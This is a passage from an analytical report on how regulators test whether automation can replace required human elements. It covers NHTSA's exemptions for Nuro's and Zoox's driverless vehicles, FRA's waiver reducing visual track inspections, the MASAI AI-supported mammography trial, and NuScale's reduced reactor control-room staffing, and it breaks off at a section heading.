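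Bayesian methods let a developer count earlier evidence. Suppose an older version of driving software has gone 50 million miles and a new version 10 million, and neither has had a serious crash. The new version's record alone only rules out rates of serious crashes above 3 in 10 million miles. If the regulator treats the two versions as the same system, and starts with no other opinion about the rate, the limit becomes 3 in 60 million, but five-sixths of that evidence comes from software no longer in use. If the regulator counts the old miles at only a fifth of their value, the limit is 3 in 20 million. The right discount depends on how much the developer changed the software, and no formula can settle it, so the developer should agree on it with the regulator before seeing the new results.

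Staged release produces real field data while limiting the harm if the system is worse than expected. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for this reason, along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix grew from about 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Developers usually start in the easiest places, so early results can overstate how safe the system will be elsewhere.

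Checking the results at every stage also increases the chance of wrongly passing a system. If a developer runs a test with a 2.5 per cent error rate at five points as the data build up, and stops as soon as the system passes, a system that is worse by the full margin has about a 7 per cent chance of passing. The developer can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold at each check, as long as it decides the number of checks in advance.

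## Exemptions from US vehicle safety standards for driverless vehicles

Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, but most companies that want to run driverless vehicles have driven far too few. NHTSA has still found two driverless vehicles as safe as ones that meet the standards: Nuro's delivery vehicle in 2020 and Zoox's robotaxi in 2026. It could do so because it compared the vehicles' equipment and not how well their software drives.

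### The general exemption

NHTSA grants these exemptions under 49 U.S.C. 30113, following the procedures in part 555 of its regulations. The agency must find that an exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the objectives of the vehicle safety law. The applicant must also satisfy at least one of four grounds. The table lists the terms of each ground, as given in NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (July 2026).

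| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Limit on numbers | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship, and the company tried in good faith to comply | Open only to companies that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The feature is at least as safe as the standard it departs from | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
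| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would not unreasonably lower the vehicle's safety | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
| Overall safety | The vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as nonexempt vehicles | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |

Only the last ground requires the whole vehicle to be as safe as a compliant one. A small company in financial trouble doesn't have to show equal safety, although NHTSA could still refuse the exemption as contrary to the public interest if the vehicle were dangerous.

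The public-interest finding is much broader than the safety comparison. NHTSA wrote in *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) that it may consider innovation, economic and environmental effects, and the safety of the transport system as a whole. On the overall-safety ground, a benefit such as cleaner air can help only a vehicle that has already passed the safety comparison, so it cannot make up for weak brakes.

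The law caps sales, but many robotaxi companies don't sell their cars, so NHTSA also counts exempt vehicles that a company leases out or operates commercially toward the 2,500 limit. The two- or three-year period limits how long the company may build exempt vehicles, and each vehicle remains subject to the exemption's terms for as long as it exists. A company that applies for renewal at least 60 days before the period ends keeps its exemption until NHTSA decides. The agency can end or change an exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest or if the company obtained it with false information. Anyone with an interest in the matter can ask NHTSA to do so.

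Zoox's August 2025 demonstration exemption, granted under 49 U.S.C. 30114, did not require a finding of equal safety or allow commercial service. A general exemption allows a company to charge passengers, but NHTSA must first invite public comment and make its safety finding. A developer can use both in sequence. Zoox applied for its general exemption less than three weeks after receiving the demonstration exemption, so it could gain road experience while NHTSA reviewed the application.

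Until July 2026, part 555 appeared to cover only vehicles built after an exemption took effect, which would have prevented a demonstration fleet from later carrying paying passengers. NHTSA has removed that restriction, according to *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. Zoox can now use its 105 existing cars commercially. Companies can also start production before NHTSA decides, at the risk of building cars they won't be allowed to use.

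### What an application must contain

When NHTSA receives an application, it publishes a notice and puts the documents in a public docket. It may ask the company for more information before it invites comments. It publishes the reasons for its decision, and a company it turns down can apply again with new evidence or arguments.

An application on the overall-safety ground must contain the following:

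1. The text or substance of each requirement that the vehicle does not meet, and a detailed description of how it differs from a compliant vehicle.
2. Any safety features that come as standard equipment and that no federal standard requires.
3. The results of any tests that the vehicle failed, expressed as a comparison with the standard. If a standard allows 70 metres and the vehicle needs 72, the company must report both figures.
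4. The results of any tests showing that the vehicle's overall safety exceeds that of a compliant vehicle.
5. Other arguments for equal safety, such as an independent assessment of the company's engineering.
6. Grounds for saying that compliance would prevent the company from selling the vehicle.
7. A statement of whether the company intends to comply once the exemption ends, and a commitment to stay within 2,500 vehicles a year.
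8. Reasons why the exemption would be in the public interest.

The list of extra safety features matters because the test is overall safety. A company whose car has a stopping distance two metres over the limit could argue that better airbags make up for it. NHTSA's guidance gives no formula for weighing one against the other, and it sets no margin or minimum number of tests. An applicant can therefore rely largely on engineering arguments, as Nuro successfully did.

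The requirement about sales applies to the vehicle as designed. The standard prevents Zoox from selling its car without a brake pedal, even though it could presumably add one and sell the car. NHTSA accepts a statement that the standard prevents such a sale, along with an explanation of how the vehicle departs from the standards and why it is equally safe. An applicant that has already explained this elsewhere in the application need not repeat it.

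For a vehicle with an ADS, the agency suggests providing much more information. It asks where, when and in what weather the vehicle will operate, and how the company will keep it within those limits. It also asks how far the software has driven and in what circumstances, with a list of any incidents that caused death or injury and any property damage on public roads in the past five years. Other requested items are the safety case, the shortest distance in which the ADS can stop the vehicle from top speed, and how police and firefighters can move the vehicle. If the company uses remote assistants, NHTSA asks how many vehicles each one looks after. A manufacturer that buys its software from another firm should explain how it can vouch for that software.

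This information is optional. NHTSA uses it mainly to decide whether an exemption is in the public interest and what conditions to set, but an applicant can also offer it as evidence of equal safety. Sidley expects the preparation to take considerable resources.

### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Nuro's R2X was an electric vehicle that carried goods, had no seats or driving controls, and had a top speed of 25 miles an hour. These features made it a low-speed vehicle, a class NHTSA created in 1998 because people were starting to use electric vehicles the size of golf carts on public roads. The agency saw no need to apply the full set of standards to slow, light vehicles that were usually driven only in places such as golf courses and planned communities. A low-speed vehicle must meet one main standard, FMVSS No. 500, which requires basic equipment such as headlamps, mirrors, a windshield and a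 backup camera.

Nuro applied in October 2018 for an exemption from three of these requirements. The table gives its argument for each.

| Requirement | Purpose | Why it did not apply | How compliance might do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | To show the driver what is behind | The ADS uses cameras and other sensors | Exterior mirrors stick out and can hit pedestrians |
| Windshield of approved glazing | To keep people from being thrown out and to let the driver see ahead | The vehicle carries nobody, and the ADS does not look through the windshield | Heavy glass in a rigid frame would rule out a softer, rounded front that crumples |
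| Limit on how long the backup image stays on after reversing | To avoid distracting a driver who is moving forwards | The ADS can process all its cameras at once | The ADS would lose its rear view while moving forwards |

NHTSA accepted these arguments in February 2020, nearly 16 months after Nuro applied. It added that it had already recognised mirrors as a possible hazard, since its standard for other vehicles forbids outside mirrors with sharp points or edges that could injure pedestrians. NHTSA also exempted Nuro from parts of the backup camera test that were impossible to perform on a vehicle of this design. Nuro had proposed checking the camera's field of view through its remote operator system.

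The proof needed very little measurement, because dropping a requirement that has no benefit on a particular vehicle cannot make that vehicle less safe. There was no shortfall to compare with a margin. Some commenters complained that Nuro had not documented how well the soft front would protect pedestrians. NHTSA would have needed that evidence if it had relied on the front to offset a loss of safety elsewhere, but it found no loss.

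This kind of argument works only if the requirement's purpose no longer applies. It is strongest for the windshield, because nobody sat behind it. It is weaker for the backup camera, because a remote operator could take over the R2X, and remote operators can be distracted too. NHTSA treated remote operation only as a fallback.

#### The comparison with a compliant R2X

For the safety finding, NHTSA compared two nearly identical versions of the R2X with the same ADS, one that met every requirement and one that had the exemption. The agency chose this method because it made the comparison more concrete and focused it on the features an exemption would change.

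Nuro had already used a compliant vehicle. In December 2018 it began delivering groceries in Scottsdale, Arizona, with the R1, a similar vehicle that had mirrors, an approved windshield and a backup image that switched off within the required time. The R1 also carried no driver or other occupants. It was legal without an exemption because low-speed vehicles, unlike most other classes, aren't required to have controls that a person can use.

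Several critics asked how well Nuro's software drove, especially compared with a person. Supporters replied that this was irrelevant because a compliant version of the vehicle would use the same software. NHTSA's method also left the software out of the comparison, because it considered only the differences between the two versions. The agency noted that no federal standard regulates how an automated driving system drives, and that Nuro's road testing gave it no reason to think this system posed an unreasonable risk. Nuro could therefore put the software in a compliant vehicle whatever NHTSA decided about the exemption.

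The vehicle's class also sets the baseline for the comparison. The R2X had to be as safe as another low-speed vehicle, which needs far less safety equipment than an ordinary car. This was a modest test for a vehicle that would deliver goods on city streets.

#### Which ground to use

Nuro had applied on the low-emission ground because the R2X was electric. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a road safety group, objected that this ground would allow a vehicle to be less safe than a compliant one, as long as NHTSA did not consider the loss of safety unreasonable. Advocates and the association of state licensing officials also pointed out that mirrors and windshields have nothing to do with electric motors.

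NHTSA replied that the law requires the vehicle to have low emissions but does not require the exemption to be linked to them. It also considered the application on the overall-safety ground. Because it found no loss of safety, Nuro qualified on both grounds.

That answered the concern about Nuro, but another company could still use the low-emission ground to defend a vehicle that is slightly less safe. NHTSA limited this in a footnote, warning that established technology such as battery power cannot justify "much, if any, lessening of safety". A company with a new kind of low-emission engine could justify a larger reduction in safety.

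### The General Motors and Robomart petitions

General Motors sought exemptions for vehicles that, unlike Nuro's, would carry people. In January 2018 it applied for a version of its Chevrolet Bolt electric car without a steering wheel or pedals, but it withdrew the petition in 2020. In 2022 it applied again, for the Origin, a robotaxi it was developing with its subsidiary Cruise. General Motors stopped work on the Origin in 2024, the year after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

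NHTSA did not rule on either petition, so for years nobody knew how it would apply the equal-safety test to a car with passengers. The delay was partly the agency's fault. In June 2025 it admitted that it had designed the part 555 process for conventional vehicles and could not handle ADS applications quickly with it, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

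Robomart, which develops driverless delivery vehicles, has applied for an exemption from FMVSS No. 500, the same standard as in Nuro's case. At the end of July 2026, NHTSA was still reviewing the petition. If Robomart's vehicle also carries no people, NHTSA could reuse most of its 2020 reasoning about Nuro.

### Zoox and the eight standards

Zoox applied on August 22, 2025, after a long dispute with NHTSA over whether its car already complied. It requested a two-year exemption for up to 2,500 cars a year on the overall-safety ground. NHTSA asked for more information about the car, its ADS and its operations, and Zoox sent answers and further documents between January and March 2026. The agency took comments for 30 days starting on March 11, and the docket received 120, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026).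 The exemption took effect on July 31, a little over 11 months after Zoox applied.

Zoox's was the second part 555 exemption for an automated vehicle and the first for one that carries passengers (Sidley). Carrying passengers made the safety question harder for Zoox than for Nuro, because Zoox could not argue that nobody was on board to protect.

NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from certain requirements in eight standards and left the rest of each standard in force. For each standard, the table lists a requirement that assumes a human driver and the safety need that remains without one. The car is known not to meet the listed requirements for brakes, mirrors and wipers. It probably does not meet those for lamps, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection either, since most of the other requirements in those standards matter just as much without a driver.

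| Standard | Requirement that assumes a driver | What is still necessary without one |
|---|---|---|
| No. 103, windshield defrosting and defogging | A system that clears the windshield | The sensors have to stay clear |
| No. 104, windshield wiping and washing | Wipers and a washer | The sensors have to stay clear |
| No. 108, lamps | A turn signal that cancels when the steering wheel turns back | Other road users need signals that start and stop at the right time |
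| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a backup image for the driver | The ADS has to detect what is behind and beside the car |
| No. 135, brakes | A foot control, and a warning light in front of the driver | The car has to stop in time, and somebody has to learn of a brake fault |
| No. 201, interior impact | Padded sun visors for the front seats | The interior must not injure passengers in a crash |
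| No. 205, glazing | Windows clear enough to drive by | The glass must not injure passengers or let them be thrown out |
| No. 208, crash protection | Airbag warnings on the sun visor, and a fault light that the driver can see | Passengers need working airbags and warnings that they can read |

In every row, some need remains without a driver, so Zoox could not rely on Nuro's argument alone. The sensors now need the clear view that a driver would need through the windshield. Wipers don't clean cameras, so Zoox has to keep its sensors clean or stop the car when their view is blocked. One condition of the grant bars the cars from operating in adverse weather, which reduces the problem but doesn't cover mud or a sudden shower.

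The standards on interior impacts and crash protection mostly concern the people inside. If a car has no sun visors, there is no visor for a passenger's head to strike, so leaving out the padded visors loses little protection. But the airbag warning that usually goes on the visor has to go somewhere else. Zoox's documents in the docket include an appendix on its airbag label.

Every car has to stop, so a robotaxi's braking needs to be measured. The obvious test, an example Axios also uses, is whether the robotaxi stops in the same distance as a car with a brake pedal, or a shorter one. This is much easier than counting crashes, because a tester can repeat a stop dozens of times in a day. Morrison's statement that Zoox's systems exceed what a compliant car must achieve suggests that the car did well on tests like these.

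NHTSA concluded that Zoox's car "would provide an equivalent level of safety". Zoox had asked for confidentiality, so the docket contained redacted versions of its application, its appendices and its answers to NHTSA's questions (NHTSA). Commenters who wanted to challenge the evidence may not have been able to see all of it.

### How much the finding says about the driving

In the Zoox decision, NHTSA acknowledged that no standard covers how an automated driving system drives. It also wrote that when it decides on an exemption, it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance". Axios reads this to mean that exemption decisions must focus on the vehicle, not on the overall safety of the self-driving technology.

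The reasoning is roughly that the law requires an exempt vehicle to be as safe as one that complies with the standards, and no standard sets a minimum level of driving performance. If NHTSA refused Zoox an exemption because its software drove too badly, it would be holding an exempt vehicle to a requirement that compliant vehicles don't face. It would first have to write a standard for driving, which it is only starting to work on.

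This gap exists because the federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars, while the states test and license drivers. When software does the driving, driving skill becomes part of the car, but the federal standards for cars don't cover it.

Suppose people driving compliant cars injure 100 people a year in a city. A robotaxi fleet making the same trips would injure 150 if the cars had pedals and mirrors, and 149 without them, because mirrors would no longer hit pedestrians. If NHTSA compares the fleet with a compliant one that uses the same software, it passes, although it injures 49% more people than human drivers do. Suppose another company's fleet would injure 20 people with the required equipment and 21 without it. That fleet fails the same comparison, although it would injure 79% fewer people than human drivers do.

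#### The case for leaving the software out

The best defence of NHTSA's approach is that a company refused an exemption could still run bad software in cars that meet the standards. In the example, the company with 150 injuries could put pedals and mirrors in its cars and run them legally, so a refusal would lead to one extra injury a year. Sidley notes that most robotaxis and automated heavy trucks on US roads already meet the standards and don't need exemptions. It would also be unfair to judge the same software by a stricter test because it runs in a car without a pedal.

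This defence assumes that a company can easily switch to a compliant vehicle. Nuro could, because it already had the R1. Zoox designed its car to have no controls, and a version with a driver's seat would be close to a new car. Zoox has tested its software on converted Toyotas, but if NHTSA had refused the exemption, paid rides in its own car would probably have had to wait until the agency changed the standards. For such a company, the decision on the equipment largely determines when its software reaches paying passengers.

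#### Why the software does not cancel out for a brake pedal

Nobody was on board either version of Nuro's vehicle, so both behaved the same way if the software failed. In a compliant version of Zoox's car, a passenger might be able to reach a brake pedal, so whether removing the pedal makes the car safer depends on how often the software fails.

Suppose the ADS fails to brake 10 times over some distance, and a passenger with a brake pedal would prevent a crash in one of those cases. Suppose also that passengers who press the pedal by mistake cause two crashes over the same distance. Removing the pedal prevents two crashes and allows one, so the car becomes safer. If the ADS fails 100 times and passengers prevent crashes at the same rate, the pedal prevents ten crashes and causes two, so removing it makes the car less safe. NHTSA needs an estimate of how reliably the ADS brakes to make this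 comparison, even if it has no authority to set a standard for driving in general.

Removing the brake pedal probably has little effect on safety if the software is good, since few passengers would notice a failure in time to act. It matters more for a new system with a short record. The effect also depends on where passengers would sit in the hypothetical compliant vehicle used for comparison, because a passenger in the back of a conventional car has no pedal either.

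#### Comparing with human drivers instead

The law arguably allows a broader comparison, because it refers to the "overall safety level of nonexempt vehicles" and people drive nearly all of those. In Nuro's case, NHTSA said its narrower comparison was simpler and more concrete, and courts usually give some weight to an agency's technical judgement. A comparison with human drivers would have required the agency to decide which drivers to use and to demand data that few applicants have.

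In May 2026 a House committee released a draft bill, the BUILD 250 Act, that would require manufacturers to make a safety case that an automated truck is at least as safe as a comparable truck with a human driver. Baker Donelson describes this as similar to NHTSA's rationale for exempting Zoox, but a truck whose software drove worse than a person would fail the bill's test, while a robotaxi with the same fault could pass NHTSA's comparison.

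#### What else NHTSA can do

The safety finding is only part of an exemption decision. NHTSA can refuse an exemption that it considers contrary to the public interest, and it asks for information about the ADS in its guidance largely to make that judgment. It can also impose conditions, and those in the Zoox grant allow it to stop the whole fleet. NHTSA can order a recall of any car, exempt or not, with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

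NHTSA can use these powers against software that is clearly dangerous. They are less useful against software that drives somewhat worse than a competent person, because the difference may take millions of miles to show. NHTSA also had no defined level of driving performance to apply when it decided that Zoox's exemption was in the public interest, so others cannot easily check that judgement.

#### The objection from Advocates

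Advocates also opposed parts of Zoox's plan. PBS reports that the group raised concerns about running the car without a steering wheel. Its president, Cathy Chase, told Axios that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favour of mass deployment, and that no evidence yet showed that automated vehicles are safe.

The passage about NHTSA's authority in effect answers Chase's objection. If the agency may not demand better driving than the standards require, an applicant can pass the safety test without the evidence Chase wants. This legal point explains why NHTSA could approve Zoox without it, but someone deciding whether to get into the car or walk in front of it still needs that evidence.

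Chase's statement is too strong as a claim about all driverless cars, because Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. She has a better case about Zoox. Driving 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would show that Zoox's fleet matches Waymo's human benchmark. At 100 miles per car per day, its 105 cars would need almost four years to cover that distance, while the 5,000 cars that the exemption allows over two years would need four weeks.

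Large-scale deployment is therefore the quickest way to get the evidence, but it also puts far more people at risk if the software is worse than a human driver. A staged release would limit that risk, and outsiders could check the results if Zoox published its mileage and crashes at each stage.

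## Replacing a human inspection, reading or watch that a rule requires

NHTSA could approve Zoox's car without deciding how well people drive, because it compared the car with a compliant one. But when an agency lets a machine take over an inspection, reading or watch, somebody has to find out how much the track inspector, radiologist or reactor operator catches, and what else that person does on the job.

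### Railway track

US rules dating from 1971 require railroads to have people look for track defects. Under 49 CFR 213.233, an inspector must check most main track twice a week, on foot or from a vehicle moving slowly enough for the inspector to see defects. Once a week is enough on slower, lightly used lines without passenger trains. Where tracks run side by side, an inspector may check one while travelling on the other, but somebody must travel along each main track at least every two weeks.

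Railroads want to replace some of these inspections with automated geometry measurement, which uses sensors on a rail car or locomotive to measure the position of the rails as the train runs. The two methods find different problems.

| Condition of the track | Automated geometry measurement | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the rails (gauge) | Measures it continuously, under the weight of a train | Can measure it by hand at a few points |
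| Dips, kinks and height differences between the rails | Detects small deviations | Sees the larger ones |
| Cracked joint bars, loose bolts, rotten ties | Misses them unless the rails have moved | Sees them |
| Worn or damaged switches | Measures the rails' position but not the condition of the parts | Sees them and can test them by hand |
| Blocked drains, stone washed out from under the ties | Misses them until the track moves | Sees them |

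The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, the track workers' union, says that automated inspection can detect only 26 per cent of track defects and that the rest need a person to find them, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, an advocacy group, reports that machines found more than ten times as many defects as people did in some pilot programmes. Both claims could be true, because a machine can find ten times as many gauge faults as a person does but no loose bolts. Neither figure accounts for how likely each defect is to derail a train, which matters more than the number of defects found.

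Defects that only a person sees go unnoticed for longer when inspections are less frequent. With two evenly spaced inspections a week, a bolt that works loose at a random moment stays loose for 1.75 days on average before the next inspection. The average is 3.5 days with one inspection a week and more than a week with two a month. A monthly geometry run doesn't shorten this time. Railroads say they could send inspectors to higher-risk places instead, which might shorten it where it matters most.

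#### What the railroads' tests compared

In 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) approved test programmes in which the largest railroads combined automated measurement with fewer visual inspections. According to a letter the agency sent to the industry (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025), the five programmes used slightly different inspection frequencies, and several railroads never went below the number of visual inspections that the rule requires. Those railroads could show that adding automated measurement helps, but not that reducing visual inspections below the required number does no harm.

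In October 2023, FRA presented its analysis to an advisory group, concluding that the programmes had demonstrated potential safety benefits from automated measurement and that wider use would allow a fuller assessment. The group gave up after meeting 11 times to seek a consensus on changing the rules, and FRA closed the task in March 2024.

The railroads read the results more favourably. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, they say that long tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern showed safety improving even when people inspected only twice a month. That would be stronger evidence, because these tests did remove inspections. But the geometry cars were running at the same time, so a drop in geometry defects could hide a rise in other kinds.

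FRA's decisions in these years were inconsistent. In January 2021 it let BNSF expand its programme under a waiver, but it refused Norfolk Southern a similar one in 2022 and then ended the remaining test programmes. BNSF sued over a refusal to extend its waiver to more track, and in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that FRA had not adequately explained the decision. FRA turned down requests from BNSF, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern to expand their programmes, according to Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*, and later proposed a rule requiring railroads to ensure that automated inspections would not eliminate jobs. That may be a reasonable aim, but it is separate from whether the track is as safe.

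#### The 2025 waiver

The Association of American Railroads asked for an industry-wide waiver in April 2025. FRA received 34 comments and granted part of the request on December 5.

| | Existing rule | Industry's request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections of most main track | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Travel along each main track | Every two weeks | Once a month | Every two weeks |
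| Automated geometry measurement | Not part of this rule | Once a month | Once a month |
| Time allowed to deal with a geometry defect | Not part of this rule | 72 hours, or 48 if severe | 24 hours, or at once if severe |

FRA chose weekly inspection because it was the most common frequency in the test programmes, and said that railroads should demonstrate it widely before the agency considers further cuts. FRA found that the five-year waiver was in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety because it would allow a demonstration of the new arrangement. In effect, the agency decided that the experiment was safe enough to run, which is a weaker finding than equal safety.

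The experiment has some good features. FRA will not count data from a railroad that keeps inspecting twice a week as evidence that fewer inspections are safe. Railroads must report every derailment on the covered track, and FRA will publish their monthly reports with its own analysis. A railroad that exceeds 2 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, or 0.1 severe ones, must go back to the old inspection frequency until the rates fall.

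But those limits apply only to defects the machine can measure. Inspectors will still report the other kinds, but if they visit half as often and report fewer loose bolts, nobody can tell whether the track has improved or the inspectors have missed more. The monthly geometry runs also don't have to cover the diverging tracks at switches, and working inspectors told FRA that experience counts most there.

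Another weakness is that each railroad must compare the condition of its track with its condition just before the waiver began. Derailments were already becoming rarer under the old rule. The freight derailment rate fell by 18 per cent in 2024, according to a letter to FRA from members of the U.S. Senate (2025). If that trend continued and a railroad's rate fell by 10 per cent in its first year under the waiver, the railroad would appear to have improved, even though it would have done better without the waiver.

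So far there is little to analyse. CSX planned to start using the waiver on July 1, 2026, according to Leffler, in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*. The waiver began to cover Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, on August 2. Four trains derailed just west of the city in 2026, two of them after that date, but the railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced inspections there and was using the machines only to supplement them. The derailments are therefore not evidence against inspecting less often, and the line can't provide evidence for it until the railroad reduces inspections.

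An amendment proposed in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee would forbid a waiver unless the alternative method detects every defect condition that the rules treat as unsafe. This tests equivalence function by function. Taken literally, it would rule out geometry cars as a stand-alone replacement. Geometry cars combined with a weekly human inspection might pass. This combination would still find loose bolts later than two inspections a week do, but the amendment's wording on detection does not mention delay.

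### Mammography

Sweden invites women to breast screening every 18 to 24 months, or every year if their risk is higher. Two radiologists normally read each scan, a procedure called double reading. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could replace much of the second reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

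The commercial software gave each scan a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also used the software to help detect cancers. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial compared two radiologists with one or two radiologists using the software.

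#### How the trial made the comparison

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the double-reading group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have had about the same risk of cancer. The researchers also measured the human baseline in the same programme over the same months.

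The trial would have needed fewer women if both methods had judged the same scans, just as a factory test needs fewer faulty parts when both methods inspect the same ones. But doctors treat any cancer that either method finds, so nobody learns whether it would have gone unnoticed under the other method alone. Randomly assigning each woman to one method avoids this problem.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as breast cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This was a good choice because it doesn't require anyone to list everything the second radiologist does. If the remaining radiologist relaxes after seeing a low score, or the software cannot recognise some kind of tumour, the missed cancers show up later even if the researchers didn't anticipate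 the cause.

#### The results

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Same, for women with extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and the other figures from Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Sensitivity was higher with AI in every age group and every category of breast density, so the average does not seem to hide a group that did worse. Earlier analyses found that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI and that 29 per cent more cancers were detected, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography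 leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A 44 per cent saving means roughly one scan in eight still went to two radiologists.

Before the trial, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20 per cent of the standard group's rate, or about 19 extra interval cancers among 53,000 women. The rate with AI was 12 per cent lower. The rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and because these numbers are small, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The AI-supported method therefore narrowly passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

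Interval cancers are so rare that more than 100,000 women were barely enough for the trial to pass. With about 90 cases in each group, the upper end of the confidence interval falls below 20 per cent only if the AI group has at least 10 per cent fewer cases than the other. A method exactly as good as double reading would have had only about one chance in four of passing.

Together with the interval cancers, the detection figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer afterwards. If the software had only caught tumours that would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the two numbers would be close. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment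 they did not need. The AI group may also have had somewhat more cancers by chance. All of these extra cancers count as successes in the sensitivity figures.

Some evidence suggested that the cancers missed with AI were less dangerous. AusDoc reports 21 per cent fewer large tumours among them, and 27 per cent fewer tumours outside the luminal A subtype, which tends to grow slowly. These differences come from groups of fewer than 100 cancers, so they are less certain than the overall rate.

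#### What the trial left out

The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to compare. It also tested only one product in one country's programme. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan, the same software would have to match a different human baseline and would save far fewer readings. The trial enrolled women for under two years, so it could not show whether radiologists keep their skill at reading difficult scans after many years of working with software.

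In the trial, a radiologist still read every scan, so a doctor remained answerable for every result, as under the old process. A system that cleared low-risk scans with no human reader would need a new trial, even if it used identical software.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) concludes that health services may consider adopting the method. That conclusion is fair because the method was compared with people doing the real job and passed a test, with a preset margin, on the harm that the second reading is meant to prevent.

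Railroads could copy much of this design. FRA could randomly assign stretches of track to one or two visual inspections a week, with the same monthly geometry run on both groups. Independent inspectors could walk a sample of each group without warning and count the defects that geometry cars miss. The difference between the groups would show the value of the second weekly inspection. Under the 2025 waiver, the railroads choose which lines to include, and a sensible railroad will start with its best track, so comparing those lines with the rest would make the waiver look better than it is.

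### Reactor control rooms

The US rule on reactor staffing, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets the minimum number of licensed operators on site, in the control room and at the controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted it in 1983, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The accident also led the NRC to require a shift technical adviser, someone with an engineering degree or equivalent who gives the crew an independent view when something goes wrong.

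NuScale, which designs small reactors, wanted to run up to 12 of them from one control room. The rule's staffing table stops at two reactors per control room, and another clause requires an operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, which would mean up to 12 people. A footnote in the rule suggests six licensed operators for three reactors, according to *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who advise the NRC. NuScale first proposed six operators for all 12 reactors, and then three: two senior reactor operators and one other licensed operator, with no separate technical adviser.

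Ordinary automation and the reactor's design would take over the rest of the work. The reactors cool themselves in an emergency without pumps or operators. The control room displays show the state of the main safety functions at a glance and link alarms to the right procedure.

#### The simulator trials

The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791) directs reviewers to assess whether safety will stay "at a level comparable to that afforded by compliance with the current regulations". The exemption rule itself requires only that the risk not be undue, so the guidance adds a comparison that the law does not spell out. Reviewers are also directed to examine the conditions that challenge operators most, and tests of the proposed crew under those conditions.

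NuScale could not test its six-person crew against a compliant one, because the rule does not define a compliant crew for 12 reactors. But in August 2016, two such six-person crews each worked through three difficult scenarios in a simulator, and the NRC audited one of the test weeks, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The company wrote three new scenarios for the three-person crew. In the first, the crew could not prevent damage to a reactor core. The second combined a serious event at one reactor with further events at another. The third affected every reactor at once, so the crew had to shut them all down. Two crews attempted each scenario. They had 30 hours of simulator training beforehand, which included only 3 of the 20 events in the test.

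The crews completed every task within the time limits, apart from one administrative task with no deadline, according to the NRC's safety evaluation, which NuScale (2021) published with its staffing plan. Average workload for the three positions ranged from 10 to 28 on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest single score was 80, for one supervisor's frustration during a scenario, which would be understandable if it was the scenario in which the crew could not save the core. The operators scored between 90 and 100 per cent on questions that tested whether they knew the plant's state.

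The closest thing to a direct comparison came from a rehearsal before the main test, when the three-person crews ran the scenarios that the six-person crews had faced in 2016. The three-person crews finished every timed task within the limit. Their workload scores were similar to those of the six-person crews, and both groups had an average awareness score of 93 per cent. NuScale did not count the rehearsal as part of the official test. The scenario files had been on a company drive where the operators could have found them, but the NRC thought it unlikely that anyone had looked.

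#### Why the NRC accepted so few trials

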